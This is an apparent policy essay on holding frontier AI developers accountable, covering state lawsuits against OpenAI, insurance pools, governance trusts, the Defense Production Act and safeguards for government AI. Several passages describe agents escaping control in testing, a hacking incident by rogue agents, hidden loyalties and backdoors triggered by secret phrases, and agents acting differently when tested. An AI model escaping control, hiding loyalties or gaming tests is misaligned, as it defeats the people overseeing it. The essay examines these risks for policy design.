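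A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole public shares, such as health or safety. The theory suits states because they do not have to trace the harm to each victim, and a judge can order the defendant to pay for repairing the harm. Courts disagree about how far the theory extends. In August New Mexico won a $567 million order of this kind against Meta, on top of a $375 million jury penalty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment because nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product.

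OpenAI moved Florida's suit to federal court in July, arguing that a count about children's privacy depended on federal law, but a federal judge sent it back in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Florida then asked the state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes the state's argument that OpenAI's leaders had themselves called for limits and "asked the government to tie them to the mast".

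On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately under their consumer protection laws. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT harmed children and gave dangerous advice. They also allege that OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing, and they call the harm from rogue agents foreseeable. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states want the courts to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and had found no other incident close to the one in July. According to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026), it also wants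 policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company".

One drawback of deception claims is that a developer that promises nothing about safety is less exposed to them. They also fit the Hugging Face break-in poorly, because the victims were not relying on anything OpenAI had told its customers.

California's suit of 16 November focuses on that break-in. Bonta alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. He also says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face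 hack*).

That answer may not help much, because if every laboratory knew of the problem, the harm was easier to foresee. Judges also do not have to accept an industry's habits as reasonable. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, although hardly any tugs had them.

OpenAI has stronger defences in private suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University by a gunman who had used ChatGPT. It argues that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In another of the suits, it argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also invoked freedom of speech, a defence one victim's widow disputes (Law360,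 *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). These defences rely on a human criminal standing between the model and the victim. There was no such person at Hugging Face, so California's case is the better test of who is responsible for an autonomous agent's actions.

Even a complete victory for California might not compensate Hugging Face. Bonta is seeking penalties, changes to OpenAI's practices and the surrender of profits, so a victim that wants damages would have to bring its own case. Florida's attorney general has proposed a law that would add fines, payments to victims and an outside monitor when chatbots are involved in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

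### Why the threat of damages is too weak

A company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose that Company A has $100 billion in assets and runs a 1% risk of causing $500 billion in harm:

- expected harm to the public: 1% × $500 billion = $5 billion
- expected loss to the company: 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion

A precaution that cost $2 billion and removed the risk would leave the country $3 billion better off and the company $1 billion worse off, so a company that cared only about money would skip it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. If the possible harm rose to $5 trillion, the company's expected loss would still be $1 billion.

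A high valuation does not guarantee that a developer could pay for a disaster it caused. Florida puts OpenAI's valuation at more than $850 billion, but most of that depends on expected future profits, and it would shrink in the disaster that produced the claims. Other claimants may also be paid first. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on a law blog, counts around 80 injury and state suits against the company, plus 29 over copyright, and argues that lawyers now have to consider what would happen in a bankruptcy.

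Courts could restore some of the missing incentive by making companies pay more for smaller accidents. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes extra damages when an accident reveals a risk of harm too large for the company to pay for. Suppose Company A's agents escape and do $20 million of damage, and one such escape in a thousand would cause the $500 billion disaster. The company could not pay $400 billion of that, so the extra damages would be a thousandth of $400 billion, or $400 million. Nobody knows whether one in a thousand is the right figure. The extra damages would also be twenty times the actual damage, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten times the damage or more would be constitutional, so a legislature may have to impose the charge as a fee instead.

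Some harms would never reach court, because a leader who seized power would control the judges, and victims of gradual disempowerment would have nobody to sue.

### Insurance and the nuclear pool

Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for a risk before anything goes wrong. An insurer that covered all $500 billion would charge Company A at least $5 billion, which restores the missing $4 billion. The insurer would also have reason to inspect the company and offer a discount for better isolation of its tests. But no insurer could pay a $500 billion claim. All the world's natural disasters in 2024 cost insurers about $140 billion. With no history of AI disasters to calculate premiums from, several large American insurers asked regulators in 2025 to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

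The American nuclear industry faced a similar problem in the 1950s, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each nuclear site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, whoever caused it. With roughly 95 reactors, the total comes to about $16 billion. Beyond that, the operator owes nothing, and Congress decides what to do.

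The pool gives competitors a reason to care about one another's safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear plant operators set up an institute that sends teams of their own experts to inspect each plant. OpenAI and Anthropic might likewise take more interest in each other's test environments if each had to help pay for the other's escapes. They would need protection from antitrust law to share what they found.

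An AI pool would have far fewer members than the nuclear one. If each of the six companies in the White House accord made the nuclear contribution of $166 million, the pool would raise $1 billion, or 0.2% of a $500 billion loss. To raise $100 billion, each would have to promise nearly $17 billion, and a flaw common to several models could bankrupt the contributors at once. The limit on the operator's liability is also a subsidy, since the public bears the largest losses without charging for them. Congress should copy the pool but leave out the limit. Company A would then be liable for losses beyond the pool, up to everything it owned, and the Treasury could charge an annual fee for covering the rest.

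### Votes, trusts and boards

Insurance policies normally exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so they would not cover a chief executive who turned his AI workforce against the state. Someone inside the company therefore has to be able to overrule him before he acts.

According to Anthropic's filing to go public, dated 26 October 2026, a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the company's board. Because the board can dismiss the chief executive, who commands the AI agents, the trustees could in principle have that person removed through the directors they elect. The seven co-founders control almost every other shareholder vote through a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes, however many shares the public buys. They lose this control once the number of co-founders in that company has been below three for 90 days, which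 would require five to leave.

The arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who want it to spend less on safety, but it gives outsiders little protection from the founders. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so and keep their votes. Suppose, for illustration, that the founders together own 10% of the company. After the gifts they would own 2%, so if a disaster destroyed $100 billion of the company's value, they would bear only $2 billion of the loss even though they had cast the deciding votes. A smaller stake also gives them less reason to chase profit, so the pledge could make them either more careful or less.

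The trust's power has no end date, but when Anthropic described the trust in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. A regulator relying on the trust should find out who can amend it now and require public notice before any amendment.

Under the restructuring OpenAI completed in October 2025, which abolished the limits on investors' profits, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release. No founder has a controlling vote like the one at Anthropic. But the foundation and the business started with almost the same directors, who would have had to overrule themselves to use the foundation's powers. California has sued both, alleging that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

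Both businesses are Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh the public's interests against shareholders' profits. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, so a hospital that either company's agents had damaged could not enforce it.

The law also assumes that a dismissed chief executive loses his power over the company. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, but he returned because the staff sided with him. At Company A, the agents might matter more than the staff. If the agents kept taking orders from the dismissed chief executive, he would keep his power despite the board's vote, so the board needs technical control of the agents as well as the right to dismiss him.

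### When the state has approved the model

If officials examine and approve a model that then causes a disaster, the developer will point to their approval, which is a serious objection to giving the state more of this work. In American law, obeying a regulation is usually evidence of care and not a complete defence, but Congress can change that. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter barred a patient's claims under state law, because the medical device statute had a clause overriding state requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over a drug with a federally approved label, because the drug statute had no such clause.

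Approval could leave a victim with nobody to sue. The federal government is generally immune from claims over its policy judgements, so if its approval also protected Company A, the hospital would bear the whole loss. But in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a claim that officials had licensed a polio vaccine without receiving test data that the rules required. Officials are therefore easier to hold to account when the law lists the tests they must run.

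Other choices in the statute can keep responsibility with the developer:

- The law states that approval is no defence against a claim for compensation.
- Officials publish what they tested and what they did not, and describe the result as a decision not to object.
- Approval lapses if the developer withheld evidence, changed the model or learned of a new danger.
- A named executive signs the company's argument that the model is safe and is personally liable for lying in it.

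A legislature could encourage developers to cooperate by shielding them from punitive damages if they had disclosed everything and followed the rules. Victims would keep their right to full compensation. The Trump administration has publicly taken a harder line. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that there would be "no liability shield" for AI's safety risks, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

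That line would be harder to keep if the government began to design the systems itself. Since *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military contractor has generally escaped liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of the dangers it knew about. If the Pentagon ordered a model from Company A on those terms, people harmed by the model might be unable to recover anything from either the company or the government.

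## How far the state should direct or own AI development

When the Pentagon writes the specifications for a model, the government becomes partly the model's developer. It could go further, up to owning the company that builds the model. The table lists seven roles for the state, from least to most involved. A government can play several at once.

| Role of the state | Legal power it needs | What it gains | What it risks |
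|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Ordinary purchasing law and a budget | Capable AI and some say over contract terms | Dependence on a supplier it cannot quickly replace |
| Security partner | The company's consent, or a statute that sets minimum standards | Better protection against foreign spies | Secrecy, and officials with influence over who works there |
| Funder or shareholder | Money from Congress, or shares the company gives away | A share of the profits and perhaps a vote | A reason to go easy on a company it regulates |
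| Buyer with compulsory powers | The Defense Production Act | First call on models and chips | A president who punishes companies that refuse him |
| Partner in a public-private project | Contracts, large appropriations, and agreements with any allies that join | Influence over what the project trains and when | Cost overruns and unclear responsibility |
| Head of a centralised project | Probably a new statute | Control of most frontier development | One point of failure |
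| Owner | A statute and fair compensation | Full control and all the profits | An enormous bill, and no separation between regulator and developer |

The first two roles leave the company in charge, but a security partnership can still change it a great deal. Belfield says protection against a foreign intelligence service might involve windowless secure rooms, a ban on personal devices, and vetting that covers employees' finances, drug use and relatives abroad. American companies generally cannot turn away foreign applicants unless the government requires it, and a company that adopted such rules on its own would struggle to recruit. The state can therefore improve security without owning any shares in the company. But Belfield also blames secrecy for Cold War panics such as the "missile gap", when Americans wrongly believed that they had fallen behind the Soviet Union.

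Ownership is legally the hardest option. In 1952 President Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. If Congress authorised a takeover of AI companies, the Constitution would require fair payment. Florida's lawsuit puts OpenAI's value above $850 billion, and Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) put Anthropic's at $380 billion in February. Buying just these two companies might therefore cost more than $1.2 trillion. Belfield considers nationalisation very unlikely because of the price, the lawsuits and Washington's lack of recent experience running an industry.

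### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Between buying and owning lies the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates several powers that differ greatly in strength:

- Priority: the government can put its orders ahead of every other customer's. Defence agencies do this routinely, including for software.
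- Forced acceptance: the government can make a company take on a contract that the president finds it capable of performing.
- Allocation: the president can direct who gets materials, services and facilities, on conditions he sets. Presidents have barely used this power since the Korean War, although they redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.
- Information: the government can demand facts about an industry. President Biden used this power to make developers report on training and safety tests, under an order that his successor rescinded.

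Another part of the act allows loans, purchases and subsidies. Nothing in the act lets the president take over a company. Its power to requisition property lapsed on 30 June 1953, as Levin (2025) explained in testimony to Congress.

The limits of the act became a practical question in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein shows that the act's reach depends on what the government demands. The government could clearly demand priority access to the existing service. If it demanded the same model without the contractual restrictions, it would argue that only the terms of sale had changed, while Anthropic would reply that the restrictions were part of the product. Neither argument is certain to win, though the broad wording of the allocation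 power arguably favours the government.

A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards would have a much weaker legal basis, because a retrained model looks like a new product. By default, the regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, although the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Courts have also grown sceptical of officials who claim vast powers under vague statutes. When the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock an iPhone, one judge refused to order it, though the FBI was relying on a weaker law. Forced retraining might also violate freedom of speech if courts treat a developer's training decisions as editorial choices, but that question is unsettled.

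Disobeying a Defense Production Act order is a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge for an emergency ruling. The threat of an order can work even without a ruling, because a company unsure of its rights may prefer to negotiate. According to Lawfare, the administration apparently dropped its threat against Anthropic within days and chose a different punishment, a government-wide ban on the company.

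The allocation power matters most to anyone who wants to centralise AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the government could compel companies to accept defence contracts and then control the supply of computing power so tightly that nobody outside its project could train a frontier model. That would achieve much of what nationalisation would, without the government having to buy the companies. Lawyers dispute whether a president could do it without Congress or the courts.

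Before the government can control the civilian market for a material, the current Defense Production Act requires a finding that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would also confine these powers to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would limit control of the civilian market to one year, plus an extension of up to 180 days.

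Neither limit would do much to stop a determined president, because he declares national emergencies himself and a year without new chips could ruin a frontier developer. Congress could instead bar any use of the allocation power that would leave the country with only one frontier developer.

Most of the Defense Production Act's powers were set to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed them. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that after a lapse, agencies could not issue new priority contracts but could arguably keep placing priority orders under open-ended contracts they had already awarded.

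### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

The American government became a shareholder in strategic industries before it discussed shares in AI developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred shares in MP Materials, which mines rare earths. In August the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat, for $8.9 billion, mostly money that Intel was already due to receive in subsidies. The "golden share" in US Steel that it acquired in June 2025 gives it more control for less money, because the government can veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad.

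President Trump extended the idea of government equity stakes to AI in June 2026, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take shares, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The article also describes a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate stock, and says Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Sam Altman's broader idea was that every leading AI company should give the same share, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reports that Anthropic had held no such talks by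 early July.

At a valuation of $850 billion, 5% of OpenAI is worth $42.5 billion. The fund that pays for Defense Production Act investments can hold no more than $750 million in uncommitted money, so the government would need a gift of shares or a large appropriation. A company that donates billions to the state may expect gentler treatment. If only OpenAI gave shares, the government would gain from decisions that hurt Anthropic. Equal stakes in every developer would remove that bias but still give the government a reason to be lenient with the whole industry.

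Governments have also built their own computing capacity. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI research. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 advanced chips, in July 2025. The European Union plans "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, half as many as Company A owns. These programmes help scientists and give the state staff who understand the technology. Isambard-AI could also help an independent team check a frontier developer, though it has less than 3% as many chips as Company A, too few to compete at the frontier.

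### The case for centralising

Advocates of a centralised project expect it to tighten security and end the race between domestic developers. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that it could apply one set of rules on when to pause. And if AI is going to transform society, elected governments have a better claim than a few executives to decide how.

Belfield accepts much of this but prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies to a purely national project. He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven criteria, using his own judgement. The allied project ranks first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. A national project ranks first only for security and a private one only for feasibility. The allied project's ranks add up to 10 and those of the other two to 16 each, where a lower total is better. These totals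 give all seven criteria equal weight, though, and the allied project ranks last for feasibility.

He bases the proposed AI partnership on the F-35 fighter program, which the United States leads and several allies help pay for. Those allies receive access according to their contributions. The AI partners would begin with a pilot, ordering the next generation of chips in advance and training one frontier model under strict testing. If that worked, they would pay for larger models and gradually absorb the remaining private and national projects. The computers would probably be in the United States, and the US government would make the final decisions after consulting the other partners.

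Allies would bring technology and energy as well as money. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, Taiwan makes the chips, and Canada and France have cheap electricity. Belfield also expects wider membership to restrain the project's leader. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, hid its spending from Congress and the vice president, but a president who had to persuade allies and companies first would find it harder to plan a surprise attack in secret. Foreign rivals would then have less reason to fear one.

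That restraint depends on the allies' ability to leave. A threat to withdraw would be serious before the project has its chips. Once the finished model is on American servers, an ally that leaves would lose access while Washington kept the model. The ally's remaining leverage would be over the next generation of chips. The partnership should therefore settle the allies' rights, including any veto, before the allies pay.

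Belfield's other main argument is cost. In 2024 he projected that a training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of chips and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, which might force companies and states to pool their resources. As of December 2026, several companies still train frontier models separately, so cost has not yet forced them to do so. The F-35 is also known for delays and cost overruns, which makes it weak evidence that a joint project would save money.

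### The case against

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the same benefits and finds most of them uncertain. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at almost all mental work. Pooling American chips might lengthen the US lead over China, leaving more time for safety. But China might pool its own chips in response, or try to slow the project by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the project as a race against China would also find it politically hard to stop and test.

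Concentrating AI development in one project has an uncertain security benefit. A single project has fewer systems to guard and more money to guard them with, but it is also a more valuable target and may attract heavier attacks sooner. The government could instead require strong security from several separate companies. Regulation could also limit racing between them, and competition has some safety benefits, since each company has a reason to expose its rivals' faults.

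The clearest harm from centralising AI development is that it concentrates power. Companies that compete for customers must sell good models to stay in business, but a single project could keep its best models to itself. It would also be closer to the government, because the president can involve himself much more deeply in one project than in five. Forethought concludes that centralisation is probably harmful overall, but it stresses its uncertainty and calls the analysis a rough research note.

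Forethought's later work on coups adds a technical reason to avoid relying on a single supplier. If the army buys AI from several developers, their systems can monitor one another, and a secret loyalty in one product need not be present in the others. With a single supplier, the same hidden loyalty or security flaw could be in every system the state owns. If outside auditors used the project's AI to inspect its models, that AI might have the same loyalty.

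A government can get much of the security that a single project would add, and some relief from racing, by regulating separate companies. Centralising would remove independent rivals, and rules for the single project could not replace them. Anyone who proposes to centralise should therefore have to show that regulation has failed, for example because companies keep losing their models to spies despite mandatory protection.

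### Testing the safeguards against a hostile leader

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes detailed safeguards for a government-run project but takes no position on whether to create one. A board of technical experts, empowered by Congress, would vote on whether to proceed at four points: before training begins, after its first stage, before the project uses a model internally, and before the model gains access to new systems. Proceeding would require a supermajority each time. Any technician could halt training through a designated contact, who would avoid interacting with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior staff, and in a dispute the board would decide when to restart. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate its risks.

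These measures guard against an unsafe model more than against a president who tries to seize power, and Hastings-Woodhouse's paper does not cover concentration of power. Forethought's coup report focuses on that danger. It recommends that legislators, courts and preferably allies oversee the project, that several companies sell access to its models, that several parties monitor the use of dangerous capabilities, and that no single official have too much power. It acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while seizing power.

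The table applies that concession to each safeguard. The entries are judgements about American institutions.

| Safeguard | How a president could defeat it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Expert board with binding votes | Dismiss members who disagree | Empty seats count as votes against |
| Staff who can halt training | Replace them with agents, or choose a loyal contact person | Only the board can approve a restart |
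| Inspector general and internal auditors | Dismiss them or classify their findings | Their reports reach Congress without his approval |
| Logs of every order to the agents | Switch off the logging or lock the records away | Agents cannot run unless a court or legislature receives a live copy |
| Oversight by congressional committees | Withhold information, or rely on a friendly majority | Funding ends unless both parties' leaders receive access |
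| Access for allies and outside testers | Revoke it | Allies can withhold the next chips |
| Several companies that sell the models | Cancel their licences | Each company holds its own copy of the model |
| Rules that the agents obey the law | Order the agents' retraining | Retraining needs approval from people he did not appoint |

Recent events show that a statute may do little to protect an official from dismissal. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the bodies on which Hastings-Woodhouse models the board.

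The wording of a voting rule can matter as much as the board members' job security. Suppose a five-member board needs a supermajority of four votes to give the agents access to military networks, and the motion fails with three in favour and two against. If the rule counts only sitting members, the president can dismiss the two opponents and win by three votes to none. If the statute requires four votes regardless of vacancies, the project stays blocked after the dismissals until the Senate confirms successors. The statute must also bar the president from filling the seats with temporary appointees.

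A safeguard is harder to remove if removing it stops the system. Belfield describes controls on AI chips that would prevent a training run from starting until several parties had approved it with cryptographic keys. A president who dismissed a keyholder would not obtain the key, but might still threaten the keyholders or find chips without the controls. Engineers would need years to build such controls into new hardware. The controls would also have to cover the chips that run finished models, since a leader who already has a capable AI workforce does not need to train another.

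Even good safeguards work only if they are in place early. Before the project has powerful AI, a president gains little by fighting over its rules, and its founders do not know who will be president later. Once the project has powerful AI, the president may have hundreds of thousands of AI agents to help find ways around those rules.

### Three options for Company A

Suppose first that Company A gives the government 5% of its shares. The 90-day shutdown considered earlier would cost the company $1.5 billion, so the public would lose $75 million as a shareholder. No sensible official would ignore a possible $100 billion disaster to avoid that loss. But the stake would also give the government little control. With 5% of the votes, it could not dismiss the chief executive, and shareholders have no general right to read the agents' logs. A golden share would do more if its holder could veto changes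 to who can retrain the agents. Congress should give that share to a body outside the president's control, because otherwise he could use it to put his own people in charge.

If the Defense Department instead used priority orders to claim 30% of Company A's capacity, it would get 129,600 worker-equivalents. The chief executive would keep the other 302,400 and could still misuse them. At the list price of $800 a day, the government's share would cost about $38 billion a year, more than the $30.4 billion that the Defense Department requested for all its DPA work in 2027. Congress would have to approve that money, which would give it real control over the arrangement.

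That control depends on the price the company charges. Company A's chips cost only about $22 a day per worker-equivalent. If the company sold at that price to please the president, the same workforce would cost about $1 billion a year, which a large department might be able to pay from its existing budget. Congress could respond by capping the number of worker-equivalents an agency may use, as well as its spending.

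For the third option, suppose Congress merges Company A with two rivals of the same size. The project would have 600,000 chips and about 1.3 million worker-equivalents, and would need about 1,300 people at one person per thousand agents. The merger would absorb the only two companies with equally good AI that could have examined Company A's models for secret loyalties. If Congress centralised anyway, it should keep one of the three companies outside the project, with the right to inspect the project's models and a supply of chips that the president could not redirect under the DPA.

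## Limits on the government's own use of powerful AI

The rules written for developers mostly cover how a company builds and guards a model, rather than what a government does with it. Suppose the Defense Department rents AI agents amounting to 129,600 worker-equivalents from Company A, the 30% share it could claim through priority orders. The company publishes its safety framework, reports its incidents and passes its audit. A president could still order those agents to search the private lives of his critics without Company A breaking any of those rules.

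Officials have supplied part of the missing restraint by refusing orders. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals still showed the country what was happening, and Nixon left office within ten months. An obedient AI system in Richardson's post would have carried out the order immediately, with no refusal to alert the public.

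In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to whoever commands them and have no built-in respect for the law. They discuss Justice Sonia Sotomayor's hypothetical of a president who orders the navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a rival. Even if the president were immune from prosecution, the team would have a legal duty to refuse, and its members could go to prison for obeying. The threat of prison does not deter an AI agent, and government immunity would block many of the victims' lawsuits.

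### Five proposed rules

Forethought recommends banning partisan use of government AI and capping the military AI systems that any one person can direct. The table adds three other common proposals. The enforcers it lists are suggestions for the United States.

| Rule | Who enforces it | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|
| No partisan use | Courts, when a target sues, and Congress's auditors | Investigations or benefits lean towards one side |
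| Agents refuse unlawful orders | Congress, by withholding money until the agents pass a test | An agent obeys an illegal order in a test or in the logs |
| Courts and legislature can read the logs | Judges who refuse warrants without them, and Congress through the budget | The logs contain less work than the supplier billed for |
| People keep certain posts | Courts, by treating a decision that no official made as void | Officials approve cases faster than they could read them |
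| Cap on the forces one person can direct | Congress through military spending, and officers who hold a second key | In an exercise, one person's credentials move more machines than the cap allows |

Partisan use is easiest to detect when it is widespread. Suppose AI tax agents choose 10,000 campaign donors to audit, from two parties of equal size whose donors file similar returns. Fair selection would pick about 5,000 from each, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50. A count of 5,200 or more from the opposition, at least four standard deviations too high, would happen by chance about once in 30,000 times. But an order to ruin 20 named people would not show up in these figures. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan warn that agents could discriminate in this way without leaving any record of a conscious decision for a court to examine.

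Logs help only if they are complete, which overseers can check against the supplier's bill. At 20 million tokens each, 129,600 worker-equivalents produce 2.592 trillion tokens a day. If the bill showed that total but the logs held only 2.5 trillion, the work of 4,600 worker-equivalents would be unrecorded. A president could ask the supplier to falsify the bill too, so overseers should get it directly from the supplier and compare it with the chips' electricity use.

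Humans should keep the posts in which a refusal matters most, such as those that approve arrests, prosecutions, lethal force and the retraining of the AI agents themselves. But approval can become a formality. An official who approves 400 cases in an eight-hour day spends 72 seconds on each, and probably reads only an agent's summary. Inspectors could test for this by inserting a few cases with obvious faults and counting how many the official catches. A president can also fill the posts with loyalists, just as Nixon eventually found someone to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor, but each replacement takes time and attracts attention.

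The cap on how many armed machines one person may direct is the hardest rule to write. Suppose the cap is 500. A general with ten human colonels, each directing 500 machines, stays within the rule because any colonel can refuse an order. If the colonels are AI agents, the general commands all 5,000. The rule therefore has to count every machine a person can direct without going through another person who could refuse. It also conflicts with the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief. Congress has firmer authority over money, since the Constitution forbids it to fund the army for more than two years at a time. Congress could refuse to pay for armed machines that can operate inside the country without a second official's key.

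### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes designing agents that are loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. Earlier scholars imagined programmers translating each statute into code. Current models can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, so a future agent could look up the relevant law, notice when it changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

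The law has to change first, because it imposes duties on persons. An AI agent is not a person, so strictly speaking it cannot break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues would make agents "legal actors" that have duties but not necessarily rights. Congress could then fund government agents on condition that each agency proves its agents refuse illegal orders before using them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan insist on this for surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, policing and prisons, but would probably not require it of an agent that designs leaflets for a national park.

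Proving that an AI agent keeps to its limits will be difficult, because it may behave differently when it detects a test, or contain a backdoor that removes the limits when someone types a secret phrase. An agency could also retrain its agents after they pass, so the funding condition should cover who can retrain them.

A harder problem is who decides what the law means. In August 2002, Justice Department lawyers advised that waterboarding was not torture under American law. An AI agent that deferred to official legal advice would have accepted this, while one that rejected the advice would have overruled an elected government based on training that a private company had designed. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan list as an open question whether Congress can require law-following agents without intruding on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. As a partial solution,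 agents could wait for a judge's ruling before any legally doubtful act that can't be undone, such as killing someone, and in other doubtful cases comply and record their doubts.

The law would not prevent every harm even if AI systems obeyed it perfectly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when a person takes them but damaging at the speed and scale of AI, and that tests of intent, on which much criminal law depends, are hard to apply to software. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records a meeting of more than forty scholars on the proposal and does not try to state a consensus.

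### The Department of War and Anthropic

The main American dispute over these limits in 2026 concerned Anthropic's contract with the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department. The facts below come mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The department gave Anthropic top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

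That autumn the department asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either label the company a supply chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security, or compel it to serve under the Defense Production Act as a company essential to national security.

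Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, had called Anthropic "hostile" in the memorandum that justified the decision. On 4 March he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

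Hegseth had used two laws with different routes of appeal, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on almost every claim. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticism, denied it a hearing and misused a 2010 law aimed at adversaries who sabotage military systems. Once a model was running on military systems, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see the department's prompts. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

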